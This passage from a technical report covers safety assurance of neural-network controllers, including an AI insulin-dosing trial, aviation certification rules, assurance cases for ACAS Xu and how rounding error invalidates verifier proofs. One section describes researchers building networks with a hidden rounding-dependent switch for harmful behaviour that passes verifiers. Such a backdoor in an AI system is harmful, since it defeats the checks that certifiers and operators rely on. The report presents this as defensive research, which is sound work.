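*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop* reports a three-site trial of AIDANET that 34 adolescents and adults completed. They used the system without announcing meals for five days in a hotel and seven at home. Their average glucose was 163.8 mg/dL, compared with 177.9 mg/dL on their usual systems, for which they did announce meals. Time below 70 mg/dL was no worse by the trial's criterion. This is stronger evidence that AIDANET works as a treatment, but the comparison was again with another system, not with the MPC.

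Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing up to July 2026 and found only seven, including the two small UVA studies. UVA has since planned AIDANET trials in other groups and over longer periods. One, listed in FindATrial's *AIDANET automated insulin delivery for children with type 1 diabetes*, has 36 places for children aged 6 to 13. Another lasts four months, according to UVA Health's *Fully Closed Loop Study for Adults ages 18 and up*.

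A third, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming*, was scheduled to run from April 2026 to April 2027. Its 50 adults are to use AIDANET for two weeks on its own and for four weeks with an added AI component that doses for meals. If all 50 finish, they will have used the system for a total of 2,100 days. A trial would need about 3,000 days without a serious event to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than one per 1,000 days, and more if some people are at much higher risk than others.

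UVA also hopes that future networks will learn from the wearer's data. If this changes the weights, neither an earlier trial nor an earlier proof automatically applies to the new network. Castillo and colleagues describe another way to adapt the network, which is to give it personal settings as additional inputs and keep its weights fixed. A solver could then check the network once for the whole range of settings, and the result would still hold when a person's settings change.

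## Aviation rules for learned components, and the code that runs

A manufacturer that wants to use a neural network on a certified aircraft has to show the aviation authority how it developed the network, in addition to any proof about the network itself. It also has to show that the program on board behaves like the network in the proof. The DO-178C standard covers both points for ordinary software, but it fits trained networks badly, and the standard that would cover them is still a draft.

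### Why a weight has no requirement

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C for software on aircraft. The evidence it requires depends on the harm a failure could cause, which is graded in five levels: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) and E (no effect on safety).

Its main tool is traceability. Engineers break the system's requirements into more detailed ones until each piece of code implements one of them. They write tests from the requirements and then check which lines of code the tests ran. If no test ran a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

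The car's requirement, "brake fully once v² reaches 10d", can be written as a single line of code that compares v² with 10d. A reviewer can read both and see that they match. In a network that imitates this rule, no single weight represents the comparison, and almost any weight can affect almost any braking command. The only explanation for why a certain weight is 0.037 and not 0.038 is that training produced that value. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes this as a broken link, because the designer can't derive the weights from the requirements or trace them back to the requirements.

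Checking which lines the tests have run doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can run all of a network program, because the program is a short loop of multiplications and additions. One test would run every line of an ACAS Xu network's program, whatever the network's weights are. Cofer thinks the main open question is how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

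An imitating network has the advantage that its reference controller supplies the required action for every state. Nobody can write a similarly complete requirement for recognising a runway sign in a camera image.

The difficulties are smaller at level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider a hypothetical network that reads airport signs in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. The network is at level D if it only reads the signs aloud to the pilot, level C if it can also brake the aircraft, and level B or A if an unmanned aircraft steers by it. By treating the training data as part of the requirements, they show how the level D version can meet the existing objectives, which mostly concern testing and the review of requirements. For the other versions, they find gaps that need new methods.

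### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. The developer has to show with adequate confidence that the process has found and corrected errors in the learning, and that the network meets its requirements on new inputs too. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps. For a network that imitates the ACAS Xu table, they would look roughly like this:

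1. Define the inputs the network must handle and how far it may depart from the table.
2. Prepare the data, and record where it came from.
3. Choose the loss, the possible network sizes and the training software.
4. Train the network.
5. Test the trained network on the development computer.
6. Turn it into a program for the aircraft's processor.
7. Test that program on that processor, including its accuracy, running time and memory use.
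8. Check independently that the team used the data correctly, and then test the whole system against its requirements.

Ordinary aircraft development follows a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through testing. Development of a learned component follows a W, going down to training, up to testing of the trained network, down again to the program, and up to the finished system. The test at the middle peak lets engineers find a bad network before they build anything for the aircraft. The second descent is needed because a network that performs well on the development computer may not perform as well on the aircraft.

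According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much performance can fall on new inputs. At first, it will accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, meaning from examples with known answers, and none at level A or B. Imitating a computed control law meets the training condition, but the cruise-control and microgrid networks do not, because their designers trained them by reinforcement learning.

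### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA has published guidance and a proposal, but no final rules. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation.

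The first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, which EASA calls Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention during operation. An unmanned aircraft that carries out its own avoidance turns would probably be Level 3. EASA's guidance first covered Level 3 and reinforcement learning in June 2026, in a draft open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

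SAE International calls the joint industry standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE, the European organisation for aviation equipment standards, calls it ED-324. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). As of December 2026, the responsible committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

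The new standard covers the data, the training and the checks on the trained network, while DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. If a safety assessment puts a collision-avoidance network at level B, its developers will have to negotiate their own terms with the authority.

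The FAA already works that way. In its 2024 roadmap, it expects existing regulations to be adequate for networks whose weights stay fixed, and treats networks that keep learning in flight as a research topic. For each project, the FAA and the company agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts.

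In one of these projects, which closely resembles the cases in earlier sections, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its permitted inputs, an account of the data and training, and test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the regulations. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the approval provides little evidence about networks that control an aircraft.

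Research on the higher levels is under way. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses Overarching Properties, an alternative to the usual lists of objectives, to examine a level A system. The report states that it is not FAA policy.

### An argument with 120 elements

The designers of the hybrid ACAS Xu system, which uses the table wherever the networks disagree with it, have written the assurance case they would present to a certifier. An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim about a system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Theirs has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the guidance for developing whole aircraft systems.

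The part on robustness shows how it works:

- **Claim:** the designers have found every real situation in which the networks are not robust, and have dealt with it.
- **Reasoning:** in each box of states, either the network passes the comparison with the table, or the stored part of the table takes over.
- **Evidence:** the solvers' results for the boxes.

The argument also includes backings, which give grounds for trusting a step of the reasoning, and defeaters, which name circumstances in which a conclusion might not hold. One defeater is that a network that copies a standardised table may still need further validation, because nobody can trace how the network reaches its advisories. The designers respond by comparing the hybrid with the table in simulated encounters.

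This format makes it easier for a certifier to find a weak assumption. For example, the case requires the networks to match only the table's decisions, which isn't enough when ACAS Xu averages the costs over several possible states. More solver results for the same requirement would not reveal this fault, because the fault is in the requirement. An argument for a real aircraft would also have to show that the solvers' results are correct and that the weights they analysed are the ones on board.

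Gabreau and colleagues later turned arguments of this kind into reusable patterns based on the draft joint standard. They warn that parts of these patterns may have to change once the standard is final.

### Could a small network reach level A?

Cofer argued in 2023 that it could, if the network has only a few numerical inputs with known ranges. The developers would need to follow the full learning assurance process and justify the claim that the network does nothing unintended. The justification could be a formal proof, another mathematical argument, or extremely dense training and test data. The ACAS Xu networks, with five inputs each, meet the condition on inputs, but networks that interpret camera images do not.

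A panellist in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* would go further and verify each feature by what it does and how it affects safety, whether or not it contains a network. The FAA is also concerned that the draft joint standard emphasises the development process over the deployed network. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the network's error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the inputs. Alsmeier and colleagues calculated all three for the chemical reactor.

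The objection to relying on proof alone is that a proof covers only the properties someone has thought to state. For example, a network that never gives vancomycin satisfies the property that rules out overdoses, but it leaves patients who need the drug untreated. A solver doesn't provide the requirement reviews and data checks that help engineers notice a missing property, or careful records of which data and settings produced the network on board. Engineers need those records to find the cause of a fault in service.

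The two views are closer than they seem for an imitating network. A proof that the network stays close enough to its reference controller in every state connects the whole network to a requirement, even though individual weights have no requirements of their own. Such a proof makes level A technically plausible for small networks with fixed weights, but developers would still need the records and the authorities' agreement.

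### The program is not the mathematical network

Rounding is one reason the program on board can differ from the network in a proof. The usual single-precision format keeps about seven significant digits.

Rounding can change a system's decision. Suppose a system advises the turn with the lower cost, and its network calculates the cost of a left turn as 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000 and the cost of a right turn as 5. In exact arithmetic, the left turn costs 8, so the system advises turning right. A computer that keeps only three significant digits and adds from left to right rounds 1004 to 1000 after each addition of 4. It calculates the cost of the left turn as 0, so the system advises turning left.

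| How the computer adds | Cost of left turn | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 8 | right |
| 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000 | 0 | left |
| 4 + 4 + 1000 − 1000 | 10 | right |
| 1000 − 1000 + 4 + 4 | 8 | right |

In the second row, the computer rounds 1004 to 1000 twice, so both fours disappear. In the third, it rounds 1008 to 1010. The same rounding happens in single precision with larger numbers, where 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216.

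The programmer doesn't always control the order of additions, which affects rounding. Some settings let the compiler rearrange sums to make the program faster, and a graphics chip splits a long sum among many small processors. Many processors can also multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. Two correct programs for the same network can therefore give slightly different outputs.

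To save memory, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. Between −1 and 1, these are about 0.008 apart, so each weight can be off by 0.004. A neuron that adds up 50 inputs of at most 1 could then be off by 0.2, compared with about 0.00015 in single precision. It is safest to treat the 8-bit version as a new network and verify it again. If it also computes its sums in whole numbers, the order of addition no longer affects the result, provided that every sum fits in the memory reserved for it.

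A correct command can also arrive too late. If the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 22.4 m/s and full braking starts a tenth of a second late, it hits the obstacle at 4.7 m/s. A network's running time is easier to bound than an optimiser's, but other programs on the same processor can still delay the network.

The code around the network scales the measurements before they reach the network and converts its output into a command. A mistake with units in this code would make even a perfect network unsafe. Both EASA and the draft joint standard therefore treat the network and this code as one component. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers can check whether the deployed network matches the trained one only after integrating it into the larger system.

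### Proofs that fail on the deployed program

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong in practice. They found inputs to normally trained image classifiers that contradict a complete verifier's results. They also constructed networks that cause an incomplete verifier to give wrong answers.

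To guard against rounding error, verifiers commonly round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the exact result always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this isn't enough, because the limits apply to the output of the mathematical network, and the deployed program may produce a different output.

In the three-digit computer example, suppose the verifier adds in the order 1000 − 1000 + 4 + 4. Every step is exact, so it proves that a left turn costs 8 and that the system advises a right turn. If the program on the aircraft adds in the order 1000 + 4 + 4 − 1000, it gets 0 and advises a left turn. The verifier's proof is correct for the formula but false for the program on the aircraft.

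Szász and colleagues built networks containing a sum that gives one result on the verifier's computer and another on the target machine, which can act as a switch for harmful behaviour. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a switch, so the attack matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it can't fully trust. The digit-recognition network that Murray altered to invalidate its certificates raises the same concern.

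One remedy is a bound that holds for every order of additions. For a sum of n numbers, the rounding error is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. In the example there are four numbers, and their sizes add up to 2,008. With three digits, u is 0.005, so the error can be as large as 30. The two costs differ by only 3, so a sound verifier would refuse to prove which turn the system advises. In single precision, u is about 0.00000006 and the error is at most 0.0004, so the proof succeeds. A verifier has to do this for every neuron and carry the errors through the later layers. This loosens the bounds, and Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees about deployed networks are much harder to compute.

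The alternative is to fix the precision and the order of operations, and to verify exactly that program. If a system rounds its inputs to a grid, engineers can run the program on the aircraft's processor for every grid point. The German Aerospace Center's version of Horizontal CAS has 2.15 million grid points. Even at 514 microseconds per decision, the slowest average that Boniol and colleagues measured for the larger ACAS Xu networks, this would take less than 20 minutes. The result would hold only for that program on that type of processor. Similarly, under EASA's guidance, developers who change the platform must work out which parts of the evidence to renew.

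### Cooling towers at CERN

The same problems arise in industrial plants, under different rules. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reviews the neural controllers under study at the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. One imitates an MPC that regulates cooling towers, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, steers particle beams. Networks could also help align devices in the Large Hadron Collider.

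A team at CERN has already checked several properties of the cooling-tower network, including whether it ever runs the fans within a certain range of speeds. Solvers prove statements about all inputs, so the engineers ask for a proof of the opposite, that the fan speed is always outside the range. They hope for a counterexample, which would be an input that makes the fans run in that range. If the solver proves the statement, the network never uses those speeds, and the engineers may have to retrain it.

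Fink and colleagues consider wording such properties a major practical difficulty. A safety engineer may require that the water never gets too hot, a control engineer turns this into temperature limits, and a specialist in formal methods translates the limits into logic. Each uses terms the others may misunderstand, so they often have to repeat the process several times.

Most of the solvers they review analyse the mathematical network. They also discuss model checkers, general tools that search through a program's possible behaviour. Model checkers can analyse the code written for the final machine, so they can find errors that an analysis of the network alone would miss.

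The safety standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, doesn't cover the use of neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate equipment that brings a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. A plant could still use a network to regulate cooling and conventional equipment for emergency shutdown, much as the microgrid relies on its backup controller.
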